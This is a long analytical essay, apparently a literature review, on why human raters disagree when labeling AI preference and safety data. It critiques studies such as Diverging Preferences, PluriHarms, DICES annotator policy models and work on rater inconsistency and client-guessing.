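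Using language models for the first guess is reasonable if they disagree on the same texts that people do. Nakamura and colleagues found that 13 models disagreed roughly three times as much on texts that divided the human readers as on texts that didn't. The manual check also catches some ambiguity that a count of disagreements misses, because researchers are supposed to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible label, even if everyone chose the same one. For example, three raters who all chose the short answer about the blue sky could still recognize that the guideline permits the long one. But researchers might disagree about which labels are defensible, so the method still relies on judgment.

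The form of the question also affects how often readers disagree. For *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of how chatbots decline requests, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues had four people independently sort each of 500 refusals into one or more of 16 categories. If a chatbot writes "I can't diagnose you", one reader may think it lacks the ability and another that it lacks permission. Four people choosing among 16 categories will be unanimous less often than two people answering yes or no, even if the definitions are equally clear. If each reader independently picks the usual category 80% of the time, two readers both pick it for 64% of the items, but four all pick it for only 41%.

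### Is an item ambiguous under every question?

These counts would be more useful if ambiguity were a property of the item, because a developer could then find the borderline cases once and set them aside. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in a workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 preference pairs from Anthropic's data. For each pair, the same two graduate students rated each response separately from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better response and marked how much better it was.

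Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the two students' scores were at least three points apart. By this definition, 9.8% of items were ambiguous in the first format and 13% in the second, but the overlap between the two sets was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item.

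The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because two raters often miss ambiguity. Suppose 45% of the items were equally open in both formats, and two students had a one-in-four chance of disagreeing widely on each of them. About 11% of the items would then look ambiguous in each format, with an overlap of 0.25, close to what the study found. The students were also inconsistent across formats. Only 60% of their stated preferences matched the ones implied by their own earlier separate ratings, barely more than the 59% of cases in which two different students stated the same preference.

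The instructions in this study were deliberately generic. Students judged "quality" without an explicit definition, so one student might think of accuracy in the first session and tone in the second. With a detailed guideline, the same items might be ambiguous more consistently. Developers shouldn't assume this either way, so they should look for borderline cases again if they change the question.

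### Why the figures don't carry over to everyday use

Most of these figures come from cases that researchers chose because they were difficult. OpenAI selected conversations likely to bring out bad responses, and warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues built every scenario around a clash of values. Such samples are useful for finding faults, but they overstate how common those faults are.

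The size of the distortion depends on the share of ambiguous records. Suppose raters disagree on 40% of ambiguous records and 4% of clear ones. In a dataset like ASSEBench, where a tenth of the records are ambiguous, they would disagree on 7.6% overall. In the sample that Weng and colleagues drew, where half the records are ambiguous, the same raters with the same policy would disagree on 22%.

Many released datasets instead understate disagreement, because their makers removed items on which labels didn't match. NVIDIA, for example, dropped a preference pair if even its three closest ratings were too far apart. The effect can be large. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of pairs they considered ambiguous, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72 with the same instructions and raters.

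A dataset can also combine both distortions. To build *BABELSAFE*, a safety test in 13 language settings, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced responses close to the boundary of what the rules allow. Five language models judged each item against the relevant rule, and the researchers kept it only if at least four gave the same label. The released data therefore contain more near-boundary responses than ordinary use would, but none on which the models split three to two. Even after this filter, human raters matched the labels only 81.6% of the time on average.

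None of these studies estimates what share of everyday requests is borderline. The closest figures are OpenAI's estimates of sensitive messages in ChatGPT, where about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Together, these overlapping categories cover fewer than one message in a thousand. But most of these messages may be easy to judge under a guideline, such as when a user plainly asks for a crisis line. The estimates also leave out borderline cases on ordinary subjects, including the headache and blue sky questions.

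## Does disagreement in preference data gather on contested prompts?

A developer who expects raters to disagree mainly about politics, religion and other contested subjects might write extra rules only for those prompts. Whether this is a good plan depends on how often raters disagree on contested prompts and what share of all disagreement comes from them. That share can be low even when raters disagree on contested prompts often.

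### Rate and share

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 preference pairs, 100 of them with contested prompts. Raters split on 60% of the contested pairs and 30% of the others:

| | Pairs | Rate of splits | Number of splits | Share of all splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested prompts | 100 | 60% | 60 | 18% |
| Other prompts | 900 | 30% | 270 | 82% |

Raters split twice as often on contested prompts, but most splits still come from other prompts because there are so many more of them. If p is the share of contested prompts, a the rate of splits on them and b the rate on the rest, then

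share of splits from contested prompts = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If a share p of prompts is contested, those prompts supply half of all splits between raters only if their split rate is (1 − p)/p times the rate on other prompts. When 10% of prompts are contested, the rate must be nine times as high. If raters split on 60% of the contested prompts, they would have to split on less than 7% of the others.

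These numbers are invented, but a contested share of 10% is plausible. For *DELPHI* (2023), a dataset of controversial questions, people rated how strongly others would react to each question and how much opinions on it would diverge. Questions that averaged at least 4 on both ratings made up 7.81% of those rated. At that share, contested prompts would account for 14% of the splits instead of 18%. The share would presumably be lower in a dataset full of requests for code or recipes, and much higher in one designed to provoke harmful answers.

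### Ten causes of diverging preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) investigates the causes of disagreement in two datasets whose prompts come mainly from real users. The first, MultiPref, contains 10,461 preference pairs with four raters each. Two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the same data to train reward models. Each rater marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or marked a tie.

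The second dataset is NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between a rater's scores for two responses as a slight preference and any larger gap as a significant one. They also put back the pairs that NVIDIA had left out of the public version because raters disagreed too much.

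A pair counted as a diverging preference if raters chose opposite responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. Suppose two raters slightly prefer one response and two slightly prefer the other. That pair doesn't count, but it would if one of the four had a significant preference. By this rule, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were diverging preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

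Mistakes alone could produce much of this disagreement. If four raters each chose the wrong answer 10% of the time, they would disagree on about 34% of the pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore read the pairs to look for possible reasons for disagreement. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then tested the list by coding 50 new pairs from each.

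| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description or a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot: a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
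| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat at two levels of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Physically disciplining a pet: an objection or a list of methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | A garbled sum: "not possible" or an attempt | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing versus refusing | Why Latinos are "privileged": two ways to reject the premise | 20% | 0% |
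| Errors | A mathematical method: a wrong answer that raters may not notice | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset because many pairs had more than one cause. The four style causes (verbosity, format, taste and complexity) account for about half of the causes recorded in MultiPref and two-thirds of those in HelpSteer2. Neither the necklace question nor the choice between a list and headings involves a moral or political dispute.

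Task underspecification here refers to the user's prompt, not to the guideline. PostgreSQL is a database program, and the user could have wanted either a description of it or a simulation of its command line. Each response followed one of these readings. A guideline could still include a rule for such pairs, such as preferring a response that asks the user what they meant or, if neither asks, the one that follows the reading most users would intend. Raters have to use their own judgment on these pairs only if the guideline has no rule for unclear prompts.

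### How far to trust the causes

The coders agreed only moderately about why the raters had disagreed. Kappa, which here counted two coders as agreeing only if they named exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but counts overlapping sets as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples were also only 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, so a true share of 20% could easily appear as 10% or 30%.

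A more serious problem is that the coders inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the raters. Two answers to the same question nearly always differ in length, so a coder can usually cite length as the reason for a disagreement. The researchers didn't code a comparison group of pairs on which raters agreed. If 40% of those pairs also showed a marked difference in length, verbosity would be no more common where raters disagreed than where they agreed.

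NVIDIA's written justifications support this doubt. Style was mentioned in 5.9% of them, while the coders recorded format as a cause in 32% of the diverging HelpSteer2 pairs. The justifications weren't limited to diverging pairs, but the gap is large enough that 32% may be too high.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater errors. Their coding shows that raters usually had something reasonable to disagree about, but not that they disagreed for that reason. The ranking of causes is more reliable than the exact percentages. Verbosity came up in about 40% of diverging pairs and the choice between complying and refusing in about 5%, and small samples or moderate agreement between coders would not easily reverse a gap that large.

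### Refusals depend on the choice of prompts

The two datasets differ most on refusals. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which raters wrote to provoke bad behavior, so models had more reason to refuse. Safety seldom came up in HelpSteer2. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) searched the raters' written reasons for keywords and found safety terms in 2.5% of records and ethics terms in 1.8%, compared with 25.1% for factual accuracy.

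People do mention these subjects when asked about AI in general. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected survey answers and chatbot conversations, and had 1,500 participants describe how a language model should behave. The same keyword search found safety in 10.7% of the PRISM survey records, ethics in 9.1% and fairness in 11.5%, compared with only 0.7% for fairness in HelpSteer2. Surveys about AI could therefore lead a developer to expect far more disputes about fairness and safety than everyday preference pairs contain.

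The four refusal causes in the table shouldn't be added together, because two give the reason for a refusal and two describe the comparison, so the same pair will often appear under both. Adding only "complying versus refusing" and "refusing versus refusing" suggests that refusals played a part in about 25% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 4% of those in HelpSteer2. These are the study's closest figures to the share of disagreement that comes from contested prompts, but refusals are an imperfect measure of it because a model can also refuse a garbled sum or answer a question about the death penalty.

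The study doesn't report how many of all the pairs in MultiPref involved a refusal, so we can't tell how often raters disagreed when one was involved. Out of every 100 pairs, about 39 were diverging, and about 10 of those involved a refusal. If 15 of the 100 pairs involved a refusal, raters diverged on roughly two-thirds of those and one-third of the rest. If 25 did, raters diverged on about 40% of both groups, and disagreement didn't gather on refusals.

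Even on sensitive prompts, many of the disputes were about the manner of the response. In MultiPref, cases where both responses refused were four times as common as cases where one complied and the other refused. When a user asked why Latinos are "privileged", one response explained that all people have the capacity for privilege and oppression, while the other apologized and corrected the user's assumption. Raters who agreed that the premise was wrong could still differ on whether the second response was clearer or ruder.

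The sharpest disagreements may gather on refusals more than disagreement in general does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the spread of raters' scores and used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test built from real conversations. They then read the 50 prompts that the model ranked as most divisive. In 42% of them, the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and in 16% it was about an underspecified task. The ranking looked for responses that some raters would score 1 and others 5. A response that complies with a dubious request could well get both scores, but few raters would give a good answer a 1 for being too long. These are a model's predictions, however, and no group of raters scored the same responses to check them. (How reward models handle diverging preferences in training is a separate matter.)

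### Borderline harm in PluriHarms

People mostly agree about some prompts on dangerous subjects. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied how disagreement changes as a request becomes more harmful. They started with 5,692 prompts about risks such as crime, self-harm and discrimination, and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless (level 0.0) to unmistakably harmful (level 1.0). In one example they gave the model, level 0.0 asks how a pin tumbler lock works, level 0.5 asks how to open a basic lock without lock picks, and level 1.0 asks how to pick a house lock quickly and quietly without leaving a trace.

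From the resulting 62,612 prompts, they selected 150. One hundred people in the United States rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for how much harm a helpful, accurate answer could do. The instructions defined only the ends of the scale, with 0 for a question about the weather in Seattle and 100 for a question about how to traffic children. Participants placed everything in between according to their own values and judgment.

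Participants disagreed more at levels 0.4 to 0.8 than at the lower and higher levels. One of the most divisive prompts asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. By contrast, three plainly harmful prompts that the researchers added as a check averaged a rating of 92, and three plainly harmless ones averaged 7. A prompt's topic, such as weapons or self-harm, therefore isn't enough to predict disagreement. How close the request comes to the point where people would object also matters.

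Part of this pattern follows from the scale. Ratings that average 7 on a scale from 0 to 100 can't have a standard deviation above about 26, because most of them must lie near zero, while ratings that average 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50. The comparison with the extremes also relies on very few prompts. Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, with 64% at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only about 3%, or four or five prompts, at levels 0.9 and 1.0. Because of this choice, the overall amount of disagreement in PluriHarms doesn't indicate how common such disagreement is in ordinary chatbot traffic.

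The researchers also measured how well different kinds of information accounted for the ratings:

| Information used | Share of the variance in harm ratings |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the kind of harm and the values involved | 0.273 |
| Traits of the rater, such as education, politics and moral outlook | 0.023 |
| Traits of the rater and their interactions with one another | 0.069 |

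The figures cover variance in all the ratings, including differences between prompts on which everyone agrees, so we can't infer from them that disagreement depends mostly on the prompt and hardly at all on the rater. If all 100 people had rated the weather question 0 and the trafficking question 100, the prompts would explain all the variance even though nobody disagreed. Li and colleagues point out that rater traits couldn't have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts.

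Individual raters had standards of their own. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the group's average ratings as examples, the error was 0.254. Some of the improvement may come from how people use a scale, since some may avoid the ends while others use mostly the ends. Raters also aren't perfectly consistent, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats large swings in a person's ratings within a single theme of harm as a possible sign that the person has no settled view. Still, if disagreement in PluriHarms were only carelessness, it would be hard to explain why personal examples improved the predictions.

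### Comparing topics within one pool of raters

Measuring directly how much more often raters disagree on contested prompts would require a dataset with both contested and ordinary prompts, and with individual choices from several raters for each pair. Few datasets have all of this. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares groups of raters, says that preference data with separate labels from several raters per item is scarce.

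PRISM comes close to testing whether raters disagree more on contested prompts. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Many of the conversations on controversial topics were about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while recipes and travel were more common when participants could choose any topic. Participants had no guideline on what makes a good response. But each conversation had only one participant, so no two people rated the same responses.

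The PRISM data show that the kind of conversation affects which model people prefer. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. This could happen even if everyone agreed, provided that one model was better at controversial subjects. Stronger evidence of disagreement on a contested prompt comes from seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked some form of "Does God exist?" Their preferences differed even though their prompts were nearly identical, but there is no matching figure for uncontested prompts, such as requests for recipes.

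The clearest comparison by topic comes from a different kind of task. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared pairs of long research reports written by AI models. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8%. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts.

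If each response in a pair is equally likely to win, these values mean that two experts disagreed on about 25% of the pairs on law and 33% of those on the arts. The difference between topics was therefore fairly small, and the topics with more disagreement weren't the most political. Experts can check whether a report describes a law correctly, even if people argue about the law itself, while judging whether a report on painting is well written depends more on taste.

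Other datasets show that subject matter can have a stronger effect on disagreement when the task involves values. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) collected ratings of associations between nationalities and attributes. Negative traits were almost three times as common among the 20% of associations with the most varied ratings as among the rest, while sports and recreation produced the most agreement. However, participants were rating stereotypes rather than choosing between two responses.

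The differences were smaller in *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages. Kappa between human raters and GPT-4o was lowest for deliberately tricky or ambiguous prompts, at 0.56, followed by 0.61 for prompts about political manipulation, 0.68 for harmless prompts and 0.71 for harmful instructions. These figures compare people with a model rather than with one another, and kappa also depends on how common each label is, so the gap of 0.07 between political and harmless prompts is weak evidence that disagreement gathers on contested prompts.

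Together, these results make it likely that raters disagree somewhat more often on contested prompts. They don't support a particular ratio, such as the two-to-one ratio in the invented dataset. Even if that ratio is right, contested prompts would account for most of the disagreement only if they made up more than a third of all prompts.

### An ordinary prompt with contested answers

The responses also influence what raters can disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries using 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel recommendations. For each of 20 prompts, participants chose among a language model's default answer and three responses that the researchers had prepared to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, even though the prompts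 were ordinary.

In the paper's example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response offers comfort through faith and another gives secular advice about healing. A religious rater and a secular rater may well choose differently. If both responses are secular and one is twice as long as the other, the two raters can only disagree about length, tone or detail.

Language models rarely offer the first kind of choice on their own. Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized economic and physical security over self-expression. When they asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

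This may partly explain why style dominates in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters can't show that they disagree about religion if neither response mentions it, so the two datasets probably understate how far people's values differ. The datasets may still fairly represent the disagreement in ordinary preference data, since developers usually collect responses from models in the same way.

The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts and records each rater's choices, so researchers can use it to calculate disagreement by topic among a large group of people. But because most of the responses were written to differ in values, disagreement would probably be higher than for two responses that a model produced by default.

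### The area of discretion is wider than the contested prompts

A disagreement about style is a matter of rater discretion only if the guideline doesn't settle it. Vague advice on length, such as OpenAI's, leaves raters to decide many pairs like the necklace pair.

Prompts can therefore be contested or not, and a guideline can decide the label or not, in any combination:

| | The guideline decides | The guideline leaves it open |
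|---|---|---|
| Contested prompt | Death penalty: under a rule of neutrality, a balanced answer beats one that argues for abolition | Death penalty: two balanced answers, one starting with deterrence and the other with wrongful convictions |
| Other prompt | Blue sky: a correct explanation beats "it's basically just physics" | Blue sky: two correct explanations of different lengths, with no rule on length |

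The causes recorded in *Diverging Preferences* suggest that much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data belongs in the bottom right cell. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* supports this, since its 21 principles favored neither response far more often than they conflicted, even in datasets about harm. Neither study applied the guideline the raters had used, so the exact share of disagreement in that cell is unknown.

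Counting diverging preferences would also miss some of the pairs that the instructions leave to raters' discretion. According to *ResponseRank*, about 26% of the individual labels in MultiPref are ties, once pairs with very long responses are removed. If all four raters mark a tie because the instructions favor neither response, the pair was left to their discretion but doesn't count as a diverging preference.

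The line between style and values isn't always clear. In the PRISM survey, participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of participants' free-text answers, found open disagreement about whether a chatbot should seem human and how far guardrails should restrict it. One rater may dislike a chatbot that says it is "so sorry to hear that" because the phrase is wordy, while another objects on principle to a machine claiming to have feelings. Both would choose the plainer response, and if other raters preferred the apology, a coder would probably record a dispute about style. A developer who wrote rules only for politics and religion would leave this kind of choice to the raters.

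## When the guideline is silent, what decides the label?

Suppose a user says something racist, the chatbot changes the subject, and a rater marks the response as unsafe. The guideline prohibits harmful responses but doesn't mention changing the subject. The rater may believe that the chatbot should have objected, in which case a personal norm decided the label. But the rater may also have misunderstood the task, picked an answer more or less at random, or guessed that the client wants strict labels. The label looks the same in all four cases, but the explanations make different predictions:

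| What decided the label | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| A personal norm | The rater gives the same label again, treats similar cases alike, and holds attitudes that fit the label |
| A misunderstanding | The rater gives the same label again until someone explains the task |
| Chance | The rater often gives a different label the second time |
| A guess about the client | The label changes if the rater comes to believe that the client wants something else |

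Showing raters the same item twice can therefore expose chance, but it can't distinguish a norm from a misunderstanding or a guess.

### Fitting a rule to each rater's labels

Oesterling and colleagues searched for a simple rule that reproduces each rater's labels. They call the result an annotator policy model. They chose not to ask raters for their reasons, because explaining every label takes time and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

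The method starts with a list of concepts. For BeaverTails, the researchers had GPT-4o list words and phrases related to safety, then removed near-duplicates and merged related items (for example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition"). This left 483 concepts. A program marked which concepts each text contained, about ten on average. The concepts are meant to be plain facts, such as a mention of a weapon, so that only the rule contains a judgment about harm.

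One version of the rule works like a weighted checklist:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 if the text contains that concept and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is a concept's weight, which can't be negative, and b is a starting score, normally below zero. Suppose one rater's model has a starting score of −2, a weight of 1.5 for "user describes a symptom" and a weight of 3 for "response names a drug". In the headache pair, the aspirin response scores 2.5, which gives a 92% probability of an unsafe label. The response that recommends a doctor scores −0.5, which gives 38%. The other version is a list of plain conditions, such as "unsafe if the response names a drug and the user describes a symptom", and a response is unsafe if it meets any of them.

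Both versions assume that a text is safe until some concept counts against it. This prevents silly rules, such as one that makes a text safe because it mentions food. But a rater might accept the aspirin response if it also advises seeing a doctor when the pain lasts. The models can't learn that this advice makes a response safer unless the list has a concept that captures it indirectly, such as "names a drug without a warning".

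Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five LLM judges, any two of which disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails items. The fitted models predicted 71–83% of a judge's labels on the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, and 74–80% on WildGuard's data. The abstract's claim of more than 80% accuracy therefore holds for at most three of the five judges. On BeaverTails, the version with plain conditions caught only 47–78% of the responses that a judge had marked as unsafe, missing more than half for one judge.

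The researchers infer that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabeled the data, because earlier work found that people disagree more than models do. This is a rough guess about people based on how models behave. The 10–20% also doesn't measure how much the BeaverTails guideline leaves unspecified. Oesterling and colleagues describe the dataset as lacking detailed guidelines, although its makers published a guideline with 14 categories of harm.

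In a controlled test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. Comparing the two fitted models revealed the difference. In another test, they had GPT-4o edit unsafe responses so that the fitted rule no longer applied, then asked the judges again. The judge and the fitted model agreed on most of the edited responses, which suggests that the rules capture more than coincidence. The copies of GPT-4o in the first test ignored weapons or drugs because they were told to, but the method detected the pattern in their labels without showing that cause, and it has the same limit when the labels come from people.

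### What the models found in DICES

DICES is a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. In the part that Oesterling and colleagues used, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations, giving 43,050 ratings. The raters judged whether the chatbot's response was safe, and safety experts supplied reference labels. The researchers fitted one model to each rater's labels and another to the experts' labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the rater's model.

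Some raters marked responses as unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues count this as an operational failure because the task was to judge the response alone. Other raters objected when the chatbot deflected or changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. A third group objected to follow-up questions, which can encourage a user to continue with a harmful topic. The experts had marked both kinds of response as safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either, so the researchers attribute these raters' labels to policy ambiguity.

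The labels on deflection and follow-up questions are good evidence that a rater can fill a gap in the guidelines the same way across several conversations, but weaker evidence that the rater is applying a personal norm. A rater may flag deflection because silence seems to condone racism, because they wrongly think the policy requires an explicit refusal, or because they expect a client who pays for safety labels to prefer caution. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why.

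Even the operational failure could reflect a norm. A rater who thinks a chatbot should end any conversation with an abusive user would flag a polite reply, and could get the same fitted rule as a rater who had misread the task. It is also unclear how many raters were in each group, since the researchers write only that "some" raters showed each pattern. With only 350 labels for choosing among a long list of possible rules, some of the rules fitted to individual raters may match their labels by chance.

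### Would the same rater choose the same label again?

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) says developers should check whether each rater gives the same item the same label twice. It offers the analogy that people can have different favorite ice cream flavors, but a person asked twice should name the same one. The researchers knew of no earlier work on hate speech that had made this check.

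A small test suggests that chance plays a large part in preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

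Someone who departs from their usual choice one time in five would repeat a choice about this often, and two people with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would agree no more often. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so this much inconsistency could explain all of their disagreement even if they had the same values. The comparison is rough because the ten participants were giving their own preferences and had no guideline to make them more consistent. A change to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch, so not every mismatch was a reversal.

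Raters were also inconsistent in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), which includes 250 texts that raters scored twice for subjectivity. One rater's first and second scores correlated at only 0.58, and another's at only 0.42. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, so each rater's second scores correlated more strongly with the other's than with their own first scores. One likely reason is that some of the 250 texts had initial scores more than 50 points apart. Such a gap often involves a slip, which a rater is unlikely to repeat. The raters may therefore be more consistent on ordinary texts than these correlations suggest.

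People can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. They rescored some pairs after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, and every new score was within one point of the original. But raters agreed only weakly with one another on similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33). We would expect these results if each rater applied a settled standard that others didn't share. However, one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and judging similarity doesn't require moral values.

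### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a preference. They found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person gave the same model's identical reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real opinion. In another 14, they thought people had formed a view on the spot, depending on what came to mind. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

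The 44 cases don't show how common such swings are, because the researchers chose them for their large swings. In the main analysis, ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. In a check that used the same similarity threshold, they differed by that much in 55% of about 44,000 pairs. An identical reply can also deserve different ratings in different conversations. One person gave a chatbot 100 and then 50 for saying "You're welcome" after being thanked for its advice, and the advice may have been better the first time.

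PluriHarms participants never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each participant's ratings of prompts that meant the same thing. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That difference is hard to defend, but others may reflect a view about the wording. Someone rated a question about how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app at 93, and a similar question that began "I'm studying penetration testing" at 12. A rater who gives weight to a user's stated purpose could defend rating the second question lower, even if not by this much.

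The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one theme of harm / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

This ratio doesn't measure whether raters contradict themselves. Suppose three prompts about locks ask how a lock works, how to open one without tools, and how to break into a house quietly. One rater scores them 10, 50 and 90, and another gives each of them 80. If both raters follow the same pattern in every theme, the first rater's ratio will be about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The second rater's ratio will be 0, provided that their scores differ between themes, even though the first rater has arguably read the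 prompts more carefully.

The source of the 18.6% figure is also unclear. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and repeatedly sampled five raters per prompt. According to the appendix, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts with only the more consistent half, and for 11 with only the less consistent half. That totals 28 of 150 prompts, or about 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. If so, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts. The researchers didn't report the effect of removing a random half, which would also change some verdicts on prompts close to the dividing line of 50.

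The less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments bias the data toward leniency, but raters who judge each request on its details could produce the same pattern. Most raters had a ratio below 1, meaning their scores within a theme were more alike than random scores would be. So although chance clearly affects these ratings, it can't account for all of them.

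Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, which would raise labeling costs by a similar percentage. They point out that repeats can't expose a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader, because that rater would apply the same reading each time.

### Guessing what the client wants

Raters whose labels need a reviewer's approval have a reason to set aside their own view. Suppose a rater thinks changing the subject is harmless but believes there is a 70% chance that the reviewer considers it unsafe. If the reviewer rejects labels that don't match their own, an honest label has a 30% chance of approval and "unsafe" has a 70% chance. The rater will probably choose "unsafe", and will do so again if the item returns. Five raters with the same belief about the reviewer would agree perfectly, and a rule fitted to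 their labels would make all of them look strict about changing the subject.

Some raters work under pressure to give the labels a client wants. The BeaverTails team rejected every batch in the first two weeks, and OpenAI selected raters partly for how well their labels matched its own. In a coordination game by Hannikainen et al., rewarding players for matching answers made them read rules more literally, so incentives can change how people apply written rules. These examples don't show how often raters label against their own judgment to satisfy a client.

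Fieldwork can get closer to raters' reasons than an analysis of finished labels can. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws on interviews with 43 data workers at a company in Argentina and on three platforms in Venezuela. The researchers also observed how workers dealt with clients and task instructions, and in some cases spent several hours doing annotation tasks themselves. Such methods can show whom workers consult about an unclear instruction and what they fear will happen if they choose wrongly, but not what share of labels they chose by guessing what the client wanted.

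To estimate that share, a developer could give two groups of raters the same guideline and items, but tell one group that the client values caution and the other that it values direct answers. Labels that differ between the groups would depend on guesses about the client. None of the rating studies in this section ran such an experiment. Such guesses are less likely to explain the reversals in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, because its participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive and did not have to work out a client's standard.

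### Attitudes, age and background

If raters fill gaps with their own norms, labels should vary with their beliefs. Researchers studied this in hate speech and toxic language before they turned to chatbot safety. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that personality and age substantially influenced how people labeled hate speech, and concluded that attempts to make a diverse group of raters consistent "may never fully succeed". It used a new set of rating scales and few examples, so the size of the influence is uncertain. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), by Sap and colleagues, studied how raters' beliefs and identities affect the detection of toxic language, and is among the works that Oesterling and colleagues cite for the influence of personal identity.

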